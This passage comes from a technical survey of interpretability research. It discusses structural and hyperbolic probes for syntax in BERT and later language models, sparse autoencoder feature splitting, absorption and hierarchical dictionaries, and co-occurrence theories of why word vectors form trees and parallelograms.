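John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more general check, the *control task*, in 2019. For a probe of parts of speech, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, then trains the same probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. In their experiments, a probe with a hidden layer was hardly better than a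 linear one at predicting real parts of speech but much better at predicting random tags, so its success was weaker evidence about the model. A control task detects memorisation, but it does not detect when a probe learns grammar from the parse trees, so the untrained network is still needed.

Even a restricted probe's score depends on how researchers train it. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that had the same parameterization but a different training objective. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more links in English, but the structural probe's predicted distances correlated better with distances in the parse tree. Researchers therefore can't treat a score of 80% as a measure of how much syntax BERT encodes.

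A probe can also use meaning to guess which words are linked, since "bark" is more likely to go with "dogs" than with "fleas". *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this with sentences that have normal grammar but invented words, like "The blick with morps gleaves". Probes trained on ordinary sentences did worse on these, though most still beat the baselines. The probes had therefore relied partly on meaning rather than syntax.

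None of these checks establishes that the model uses the tree, which requires changing the representation and seeing what happens to the output.

### The hyperbolic probe

Chen and colleagues asked whether the parse trees in BERT would be easier to recover in hyperbolic space. Their probe applies a linear map to each word vector, as before. It then uses the exponential map to move the result into a Poincaré ball with curvature −1, and fits the squared hyperbolic distances between words to their distances in the parse tree.

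| Vectors | Links, flat | Links, hyperbolic | Roots, flat | Roots, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, without context | 26.8% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 85.1% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The hyperbolic probe recovered 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more of the links from the trained models than the Euclidean probe did. Its advantage was greatest for long sentences and for relations that tend to span many words. It had no advantage on context-free vectors, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it is more sensitive to syntax without being a better parser. They did not include the untrained layer, the strongest of Hewitt and Manning's baselines.

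The hyperbolic probe had 64 dimensions, whereas the flat probe's scores are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published, which came from full matrices with 768 or 1,024 dimensions. The extra dimensions favour the flat probe if capacity matters, but the identical scores also mean that different teams trained the two probes.

The depth results show that this could matter. The exponential map doubles every vector's distance from the origin and otherwise changes only the distances between vectors. The depth probe uses only distance from the origin, so the hyperbolic version computes the same function as a flat probe of rank 64 with every entry of its matrix doubled. Curvature therefore can't explain why it found 1.6 to 3.3 points more of the roots in the trained models. The cause must be the training or the smaller matrix, and either could also have contributed to the gain in links.

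The paper also includes better-matched experiments. Chen and colleagues compared the two probes at the same rank on BERT-base, and the hyperbolic one scored higher, especially at low ranks. When they varied only the curvature, the score was best near −1 and fell to that of the flat probe as the curvature approached zero. This is good evidence that curving the space improves the recovery of links.

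It is less clear whether the space has to be hyperbolic, because using a hyperbolic space also makes the probe non-linear. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) used a radial basis function kernel instead, which amounts to mapping the vectors into a flat space with many more dimensions and measuring straight-line distances there. With the same number of parameters as the linear probe, it scored significantly better in all six languages tested. A linear probe therefore misses some of the syntax in the vectors, but a probe can recover more of it without hyperbolic distances. A fair test would compare the hyperbolic probe with the kernel probe.

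Squared flat distances can model any sentence's tree exactly, although Chen and colleagues also blame the flat probe's "incapacity of modeling trees". Their hyperbolic probe fits squared distances too, so directly linked words are meant to be only 1 apart in hyperbolic distance, and words 16 links apart only 4. Sarkar's construction fits unsquared distances and needs links about 14 long to bring the error in a binary tree below 10%. When two perpendicular links each have length 1, the squared distance between their far ends is 2.29 in hyperbolic space, compared with 2 in flat space. The hyperbolic probe is therefore closer to a slightly bent version of the perpendicular-branch arrangement than to the trees that made hyperbolic space popular.

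The other task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probe placed one reference point for each class and classified a review by the distances from its words to the two points. On layer 9 of BERT-base, the hyperbolic probe's accuracy was 84.9%, against 81.7% for the flat probe. On layer 10 it was 84.2% against 83.5%. When the reference points were fixed in advance instead of trained, the hyperbolic probe led by 5.8 points on layer 9 and 5.4 on layer 10. The test set had 1,067 reviews, so sampling error alone could produce the 0.7-point gap on layer 10. The task has two opposite classes and no branches, so even the larger gaps aren't evidence of a tree.

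### Current models

Researchers still use the structural probe on current models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained a rank-64 probe on web text for each layer of several models, then compared the estimated distance between two chosen words across different versions of a sentence. The average estimate for the plain version was around 2 to 3, and the other versions shifted it by roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The text and grammatical scheme both differ from Hewitt and Manning's, so scores from the two studies wouldn't be directly comparable. Most current models also process text only from left to right, so a word's vector can't reflect the words after it, whereas BERT uses the whole sentence. An untrained version of the same model is therefore a better comparison than BERT.

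A single score for all links doesn't show which parts of the tree a probe gets right. A probe could link every "the" to its noun and still fail on clauses. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes tend to link words that are close together in the sentence and have trouble with deeply nested structures. A probe can also gain least in those structures by guessing that neighbours are linked.

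Distances alone leave out the type and direction of each link. The table for "The dog with fleas barks" doesn't show that "dog" is the subject, or even that it depends on "barks" rather than the reverse. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced a *Polar Probe* that reads this information from the direction of the difference between two word vectors. All subjects, for example, would lie in roughly the same direction from their verbs. The paper reports that the probe recovers the type and direction of links from the middle layers of several models.

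A strict version of this code would conflict with the perpendicular branches. In "big brown dog", both adjectives have the same relation to "dog". If that relation always had the same direction and length, "big" and "brown" would be at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. A model can avoid this by giving each link one part shared by all links of its type and another that distinguishes it from other links, but then neither the directions nor the distances are exact. The Polar Probe's success is therefore evidence for both meaningful directions and a tree, but it also limits how perfect the tree can be.

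Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) extended this work to networks that learn from sound in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) describes their result for Wav2Vec2, a speech model trained on 900 hours of recordings for up to 400,000 steps. The parse trees they extracted from it were about as accurate as those from text models, although it was trained without text or grammatical labels. In the second paper's own experiments, scores for most kinds of linguistic information barely improved between 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, and only the structural probe's score rose consistently across models, which suggests that syntax takes longer to learn than the other properties tested.

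That result compares speech with text, so it doesn't show whether curvature would help. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* both use squared Euclidean distances, so they don't test this on current models either.

### Trees in reasoning

In *H-Probes* (the "H" stands for hierarchy), Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied similar probes to reasoning. They gave language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters small binary trees with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. They reduced the model's vectors for the nodes in its answer to ten dimensions, then trained two linear, Euclidean probes, one to predict the tree distance between two nodes and the other to predict a node's depth.

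Both probes beat versions trained on shuffled trees, particularly in the later middle layers, and both did better when the model's answer was correct. The distance probe also worked on deeper trees than those in its training data, but the depth probe's correlation fell to about 0.2 to 0.3. On school mathematics problems, where another language model had judged how the reasoning steps depended on each other, the best correlations for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, or about 8% and 24% of the variance.

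The distance result could come from the positions of nodes in the written answer, and shuffling the trees does not rule this out. On a shortest path, the number of links between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the answer. For the half of the data with only one start and one destination, a probe that uses only position would therefore be right whenever the model is. It would also work on deeper trees and do worse on wrong answers, as the distance probe did. Paths through a third node would be a better test because they can double back, as would a baseline like Hewitt and Manning's that uses only word order.

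The H-probes also fit tree distances with plain Euclidean distances instead of squared ones, so they can't fit the seven-node trees exactly. If a hyperbolic probe outperformed them, that might be only because the H-probes use plain distances.

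## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders form a tree?

Unlike a structural probe, which tests for a tree supplied by a researcher, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels or a tree. Any hierarchy among its features may still come partly from the training objective, which affects which features end up in the dictionary. When one feature always accompanies another, merging them lowers the training loss, which can hide a real hierarchy or make a loose association look like one.

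### What the autoencoder minimises

The autoencoder approximates a representation x by a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and each weight fᵢ is zero or positive. An entry is active, or "fires", when its weight is above zero. To compute the weight, the autoencoder takes the dot product of x with a second vector, the entry's detector, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the directions and detectors to minimise

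‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the activations with strength λ. If the directions could have any length, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some designs penalize the number of nonzero activations instead of their sum, and the Top-k design allows only a fixed number of them.

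*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind sparse autoencoders: the network has many more features than dimensions, the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few features are present in any one input. A hierarchy can meet all three assumptions and still cause problems for the method, because "animal" is present whenever "dog" is.

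### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have an entry for punctuation marks, while a larger one has entries for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's entries represent new concepts, and the rest resemble entries in the smaller one.

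Linking each dictionary entry to its replacements in the next larger dictionary gives a picture of a tree. Bussmann and colleagues built a viewer for this, with dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 entries. However, the researcher sets the levels of the tree by choosing the dictionary sizes. A larger dictionary can also divide a cloud of random points more finely than a small one, so the tree should be compared with one built from dictionaries trained on random points with the same covariance as the model's activations.

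*Absorption* is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied it using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one public dictionary for Google's model Gemma-2-2B, an entry appeared to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. An entry for the word "short" activated instead.

The "short" entry supplied the "starts with S" direction in place of the S entry. Its cosine with that direction, as found by a linear probe, was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S entry's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the direction. Setting the entry to zero sharply lowered the model's score for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the entry that pointed along the probe's direction. Gemma therefore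 used a direction that "short" shares with other S words, although this could not be seen from the dictionary's S entry.

To measure how often this happens, they collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but for which no entry for the letter fired. A token counted as absorbed if another entry pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the spelling. The *absorption rate* is the fraction of all correctly classified tokens that were absorbed. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose as dictionaries became larger and as fewer entries fired at once, and it varied widely between letters. It is probably an underestimate, because it omits cases in which several entries absorb the letter together or the main entry fires weakly.

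Absorption is evidence that one feature implies another, which is a weaker claim than that the features form a tree. The word "short" starts with S, is an adjective, and describes size. A single entry for "short" could absorb all three features, although none of them contains the others.

### Why merging lowers the penalty

Suppose "dog" is represented by the sum of an "animal" direction p and a perpendicular refinement r, each of length 1, and other animals by p alone. A dictionary could have entries for p and r, or for p and the merged direction (p + r)/√2, which also has length 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every animal exactly.

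| Input | Active entries, separate | Cost | Active entries, merged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other animal, p | p at 1 | 1 | p at 1 | 1 |
| Dog, p + r | p at 1, r at 1 | 2 | merged at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Merging lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59 whenever a dog appears, without adding an entry or any error, as long as the "animal" entry does not activate on dogs. A detector equal to p − r meets this condition, since its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + r. A researcher looking at the inputs that activate this entry would probably label it "animal", but it detects only animals other than dogs. The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives the merged entry a length of √2 instead of 1, which lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.

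Merging requires no extra entry here because a dog is always an animal. If r could also appear without p, as "red" can appear without "triangle", the second dictionary would need a third entry, because reproducing r from the existing two would take a negative weight on p, which isn't allowed. Merging also reduces the sparsity penalty more as depth increases. In a chain of five perpendicular features of length 1, the penalty for the most specific concept is 5 with separate entries and √5, or about 2.24, with a merged one. In a Top-k autoencoder, merging allows another entry to be active.

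Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the autoencoder merged them as predicted. When the parent's strength varied somewhat, the autoencoder merged them only partially. For an input containing both features at full strength, the merged entry fired at 1.27 and the parent at 0.22, a total of 1.49 instead of 2.

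Partial merging also occurred when the "child" appeared without its "parent" 5% of the time. The data then contain only a strong association, but the dictionary still shows a weaker form of the pattern produced by a real hierarchy. A parent–child pair in a dictionary may therefore reflect how often two things occur together in the text rather than a logical relation between them.

Merging also affects how tree-like the dictionary looks. Suppose dogs and cats share an "animal" direction, cars and buses share a "vehicle" direction, and each of the four has its own refinement, with all six directions perpendicular. If the dictionary has a separate entry for each direction, its six vectors are all 1.41 apart and form a star with no groups. If each entry merges a refinement with its shared direction, "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.5 and are 1 apart, while "dog" and "car" are still 1.41 apart.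 These four entries form an exact ultrametric with two branches. The network is the same in both cases, so the result of a four-point test on dictionary entries would depend on the amount of merging as well as on the network's own geometry.

Merging can also remove the lower level of a hierarchy. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which one shared entry replaces several children that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. They assume a penalty of λ for each active entry. If k children are active and the shared direction misses a perpendicular part of length α from each, separate entries cost kλ and leave no error. The shared entry costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². It is therefore cheaper when

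λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.28 for ten. On synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings tested. The number of levels a dictionary shows can therefore depend on the strength of the penalty.

### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the *Matryoshka autoencoder*. It trains a series of dictionaries, each containing the previous one plus new entries, and requires each dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" is in a later one. If the "animal" entry is inactive on a dog input p + r, the smallest dictionary's squared error is ‖p + r‖² = 2. If the entry is active, it reconstructs p, and the error is ‖r‖² = 1. Training therefore favors keeping the general entry active, and the later entry needs to supply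 only the refinement r.

On artificial data from a known tree, an ordinary autoencoder's parent entries stopped firing when their children fired, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features with little overlap. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka version had less absorption than standard designs and was better at removing a chosen concept, but its reconstructions were slightly less accurate and training took somewhat longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

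The nested dictionaries also don't form a taxonomy. The smallest one benefits most from features that explain much of the variance, which aren't necessarily the most general features. A feature for dogs could appear in a smaller dictionary than one for reptiles if the training text mentions dogs far more often. The design doesn't record which general feature is the parent of which specific one.

Costa and colleagues changed the autoencoder to choose its entries by *matching pursuit*, which selects the entry that best matches the representation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the entry just chosen, which suits a hierarchy whose refinements are perpendicular to their parents. They report that, on an artificial tree with right angles between its levels, only this design preserved both those angles and the similarities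 within levels.

Matching pursuit did much worse on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs trained on this model, each with about 24,000 entries. Matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions, but it had more splitting and absorption than even the Top-k design, and its entries were harder to interpret. The dog example suggests a reason. The dot product of p + r is 1 with the "animal" entry but 1.41 with a merged "dog" entry, so if the dictionary contains the merged entry, matching pursuit will choose it first and leave nothing for "animal" to explain.

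Cao and colleagues mainly contribute a test of whether one entry is really the parent of another. Earlier work looked for pairs in which the parent fires whenever the child does. This method finds many false parents. One entry fired on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it qualified as a parent of most of the interpretable entries they examined. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its supposed children included an entry for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time entry also fired weakly on those words.

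They therefore added a second condition, that both entries must point towards the child concept's direction, which they estimated with a probe. If that direction is (p + r)/√2, its dot product is 0.71 with both p and r, but about 0 with an unrelated entry. This condition isn't enough by itself, because it also accepts a merged "dog" entry paired with an "animal" entry that never fires on dogs. The first condition rejects that pair.

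Their own design, the Tree SAE, assigns entries to parents during training and lets a child fire only when its parent does. It produced many more pairs that satisfied both conditions than the other designs. It was about as good as the Matryoshka design at avoiding absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the representations more accurately. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. However, many of its entries never fired, and some of its pairs still failed the second condition.

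These results show that a tree-shaped dictionary can describe GPT-2 small well. They are weaker evidence that the model's features form a tree, because the design allows each entry at most one parent regardless of the data. "Parrot" can go under "bird" or "pet", but not both. Training the same design on an untrained copy of the model would show how many good pairs the architecture produces by itself. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) mentions another method that learns features and parent links together. It returns a forest, or set of separate trees, so it does not assume that all features share a root.

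Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start from a known hierarchy instead of learning one. They use CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space. For ImageNet, they take the hierarchy from WordNet, with 14 levels and up to 25 children per node. Each class vector is the average of that class's image vectors, and each more general vector is the average of its children. The dictionary contains only differences, such as "cat" minus "mammal". If it contained "cat" itself, that entry alone would be the sparsest explanation of a cat picture, just as merging features makes an autoencoder's representation sparser.

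To explain an image, the method starts at the root and moves down one level at a time, keeping several candidate paths in case an early choice was wrong. It recovered the correct concepts more often than ordinary matching pursuit and classified images about as accurately as the alternatives. The gains were largest when few images per class were available. Ordinary matching pursuit was at a disadvantage because it could choose entries from anywhere in the tree. That doesn't explain the whole gain, because the new method also beat a nearest-neighbour search that moved down the same hierarchy.

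Nguyen and colleagues also report that the differences between children and parents were nearly perpendicular to the parents. As with nested word categories, this follows partly from how they built the vectors. Each parent is the average of its children, so the dot products of the differences with the parent average exactly zero for any set of images. Individual differences could still be far from perpendicular, and random pairings had clearly higher cosines. The informative part of the result is therefore the small spread of the cosines around zero.

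### The shape of the feature cloud

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) treated the feature directions that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma-2-2B as a cloud of points and studied its shape at three scales. They did not test whether the features form a tree, but some of their findings would fit a tree more easily than others.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like man, woman, king and queen. They computed the differences between pairs of dictionary entries and grouped similar differences together, but found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own early-layer representations of word pairs, such as Austria and Vienna. These parallelograms were also poor at first, because a main axis of variation tracked word length. "Switzerland" was out of place, for example, because it is much longer than the other words in its group. The parallelograms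 became much clearer after they used linear discriminant analysis to remove irrelevant variation such as word length.

This method separates labelled groups, and the labels here were the relations themselves, such as country to capital. As with Park and colleagues' concept vectors, high dimension alone could produce a good fit to the labelled examples, so shuffling the labels or withholding word pairs would be a useful control. If the parallelograms are real, they are evidence against a tree for those words, as the square was for man, woman, king and queen. They don't rule out a tree elsewhere, and they describe word representations rather than the features in the dictionary.

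At the middle scale, Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 dictionary entries from layer 12 by how often they fired in the same 256-token block of text. Entries that fired together also tended to point in similar directions. When the entries were split into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they were split into three, the English group divided mainly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers.

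Two tests showed that this was not due to chance. The match between the groups and a separate grouping by direction was 954 standard deviations above the match with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted an entry's group from its direction did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions. With so many entries, even a moderate association can produce such figures, so they are better evidence that the association exists than that it is strong.

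The clusters are compatible with a tree but are not evidence for one, because a flat set of topics would also produce clusters. The division of the English group need not reflect branching, since the clustering method returns two or three groups for any data, depending on the number the researcher sets. Features also fire in the same block because they share a topic. "Dog", "leash" and "vet" may often appear together, although neither a leash nor a vet is a kind of dog.

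At the largest scale, the variances along the main axes of the cloud fell roughly as a power law. In layer 12, the variance along the nth axis was roughly proportional to n^(−0.47), so the hundredth axis had about 11% of the variance of the first. The decline was slower in layers 0 and 24, with exponents of −0.24 and −0.25. The model's own representations followed a power law much less clearly than the dictionary did.

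Trees can produce this pattern. For a balanced binary tree with eight leaves and perpendicular branches of length 1, the variances of the leaves along the main axes are in the ratio 7:3:3:1:1:1:1. The first axis separates the two halves of the tree, the next two divide each half, and the last four each separate two sibling leaves. In larger trees, the variance along the nth axis falls roughly as 1/n, an exponent of −1. If each branch's squared length is about 1.44 times that of the branch above it, the exponent becomes −0.47.

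However, a Gaussian cloud with no branches can have the same variances. Li and colleagues compared the variances with those of a cloud that spreads equally in every direction, which shows that the real cloud is stretched, not that it branches. They also compared the real cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out the points are, with that of a Gaussian cloud of the same covariance. This is a better control, and they conclude that the features are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers. But they define their clustering measure so that higher values mean more clustering, and they report lower values in those layers, so it is unclear which layers are the most clustered.

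## Why does training produce trees, parallelograms and circles?

The word vectors in a single model can form hierarchies, squares and circles. Several papers trace all of these shapes to the training data, mainly to how often words appear near each other. On this view, a network needs no special machinery for hierarchy, because it learns whatever shape the statistics have, whether that is a tree or a circle.

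### Broad distinctions come first

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as between birds and fish. Neural networks trained on similar material follow the same order. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains this with a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix to get the predictions. A single matrix could make the same predictions, but it would learn them in a different order.

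One of their examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). A *singular value decomposition* breaks the table of items and properties into patterns. One pattern contrasts animals with plants, and moving with having roots. Another contrasts the canary with the salmon, and flying with swimming. The *singular value* of a pattern measures how much of the table it accounts for. The singular value of the animal–plant pattern is 1.73 times that of the canary–salmon pattern, because the animal–plant pattern covers all four items and includes the shared properties.

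If *s* is a pattern's singular value and *a* is the strength with which the network has learned the pattern so far, then

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the pace of learning. The rate depends on *a* itself because the pattern has to pass through both matrices, and each matrix changes in proportion to the pattern's current strength in the other. Training starts from small random weights, so *a* begins near zero, grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, and levels off at *s*. A pattern that starts at a small strength ε takes a time of roughly (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The network therefore learns the animal–plant pattern in about 60% of the time it needs for the canary–salmon pattern. With a single matrix, the rate is (s − a)/τ, and all the patterns emerge at nearly the same time.

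Learning in this order causes temporary errors. Once the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet canaries from salmon, it treats the two animals alike. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises towards 0.5 before falling back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this with false beliefs that children could not have learned from experience, such as the belief that worms have bones.

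They also generated data from a tree by letting each property pass from the root to the leaves, with a small chance of changing on every branch. Broader splits had larger singular values, so the network learned the tree from the top down. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with too few hidden neurons learns only the patterns with the largest singular values, so it never learns the lowest splits.

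A category can also be too faint to learn. Suppose a set of K items shares a set of L properties, each of which appears with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere, in a data set of N items and F properties. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns the category only if

((p − q)² / (q(1 − q))) · KL/√(NF) > 1

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties in a data set of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties then has a value of 1.26, so it passes. A network can find a category that would be hard to see in the raw table, but it won't recover every branch of a real taxonomy.

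### A tree from word counts

Saxe and colleagues gave their network a list of properties, whereas a language model learns from text. Nava and Wyart start instead from how often two nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. They compare this with chance using

M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

Here P(i, j) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i)P(j) is the share expected if words were scattered at random. M is 0 when a pair occurs as often as expected by chance, 1 when it occurs three times as often, and never more than 2.

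On average, M falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of WordNet links between the words. The fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235d), so each extra link multiplies M by about 0.29. Under this curve, words one link apart co-occur at 1.8 times the chance rate, words two links apart at 1.18 times and words three links apart at 1.05 times. M also fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose nearest shared ancestor was equally deep in the tree. Individual pairs vary around these averages, and the theory treats that variation as noise.

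Word2vec, a 2013 method, learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Nava and Wyart rely on an earlier proof that, in a simplified version of word2vec, training brings the dot products between the vectors as close to M as the number of dimensions allows. The Gram matrix of the word vectors is then approximately the table of M values, and its *eigenvectors* give the main axes of the cloud of vectors. Each eigenvector lists the words' relative positions along one axis. Its *eigenvalue* is the sum of the squares of their actual positions along that axis, so an axis with a large eigenvalue accounts for much of the vectors' length.

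Suppose four animal words have a similarity of 1 to themselves, 0.4 to their siblings and 0.1 to their cousins.

| | Dog | Cat | Eagle | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Cat** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Eagle** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Parrot** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The table has four eigenvectors.

| Eigenvalue | Dog | Cat | Eagle | Parrot | What the axis separates |
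|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | + | + | + | + | nothing, since all four words have the same position |
| 1.2 | + | + | − | − | mammals from birds |
| 0.6 | + | − | 0 | 0 | dog from cat |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | + | − | eagle from parrot |

Each eigenvalue comes from adding up a row of the first table with these signs. The row for "dog" gives 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 for the mammal–bird axis and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the dog–cat axis. If siblings have similarity *u* and cousins *v*, the two eigenvalues are 1 + *u* − 2*v* and 1 − *u*. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue whenever *u* is greater than *v*, so the coarse-to-fine order requires only that siblings occur together more often than cousins, not an exponential decline.

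If the vectors had only two dimensions, they would keep the first two axes. Mammals and birds would then be in different places, but "dog" and "cat" would coincide. With all four axes, siblings are 1.10 apart and cousins 1.34 apart, so the distances form an exact ultrametric in flat space.

Nava and Wyart prove a similar result for larger regular trees that include both general words and leaves. If the similarity between two words is positive and falls with every extra link between them, each axis either varies only with depth or contrasts the branches below a single branching point. This follows from symmetry, because swapping the branches below one point doesn't change their distances to words elsewhere in the tree, so their contributions to those words cancel. With the fitted curve, the leading eigenvalues in a 15-word binary tree are about 3.4 for the top split, 2.7 for each of the two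 splits below it and 1.8 for each of the four at the bottom.

The fitted curve also implies that the tree would be much clearer in these axes than in the distances. If M gave the dot products exactly, words two links apart would be at 96% of the maximum distance, and words six links apart would be less than 5% farther apart than that. The distortion in a 15-word tree would be about 5. A four-point test would still give a low score, largely because most words would be nearly the same distance from each other, as random points are.

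### Testing the theory on Gemma

Word2vec vectors matched WordNet trees better than shuffled vectors did, and so did Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors in the tests described earlier. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because it tests the theory more independently. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia table instead of training word2vec, so that test shows that real word counts are regular enough for the theory to work despite the noise. Gemma's unembedding vectors were learned through next-token prediction, not calculated from the Wikipedia counts.

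Nava and Wyart scored each match by how much the space spanned by the vectors' leading axes overlapped with the space predicted by the fitted curve. They drew up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 general words. Real vectors scored higher than both the within-tree shuffling described earlier and a looser control that shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law did not change this result. Using smaller trees of seven words let them include 144 general words, and real vectors scored higher than the within-tree control for most of these.

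The match is weaker inside Gemma and Llama, perhaps partly because Nava and Wyart tested only the middle layer and presented each word without a surrounding sentence. Another layer or prompt might give a better match.

The theory also predicts the right angles between levels that Park and colleagues found in Gemma. The four animals have these coordinates along the four axes:

- Dog: (0.63, 0.55, 0.55, 0)
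- Cat: (0.63, 0.55, −0.55, 0)
- Eagle: (0.63, −0.55, 0, 0.55)
- Parrot: (0.63, −0.55, 0, −0.55)

If each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, "mammal" is (0.63, 0.55, 0, 0) and "animal" is (0.63, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them is (0, 0.55, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". The right angle appears because mammals and birds are equally similar, on average, to animals as a whole.

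Nava and Wyart's artificial vectors show the same effect on a larger scale. Their dot products depended only on the fitted curve and the words' distances in WordNet, yet refinements were nearly perpendicular to their parents. Substituting random parents moved the cosines well away from 0. Even in these noise-free vectors, the right angles were not exact, partly because words at different depths have different average similarities to the rest of their category.

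These artificial vectors weren't trained to predict words, so right angles between levels can arise without a network that uses the hierarchy. But the vectors contained WordNet's tree from the start, because its distances set their dot products. The experiment therefore shows that tree-shaped similarity is enough to produce the right angles, not that Gemma's right angles arose this way.

### Parallelograms from independent attributes

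Sex and rank each divide the words in their own way, so they don't form a tree. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine, royal or plural. In its model, each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by a factor that doesn't depend on the other attributes. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. Word vectors whose dot products match this sum are themselves sums of one vector per attribute, so "king" minus "man" exactly equals "queen" minus "woman".

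Suppose two words have a similarity of 1 if they match in both sex and rank, 0.5 if they match in only one, and 0 if they match in neither.

| Eigenvalue | Man | Woman | King | Queen | What the axis separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | + | + | + | + | nothing |
| 1 | + | − | + | − | male from female |
| 1 | + | + | − | − | commoners from royals |
| 0 | + | − | − | + | nothing, since no word extends along it |

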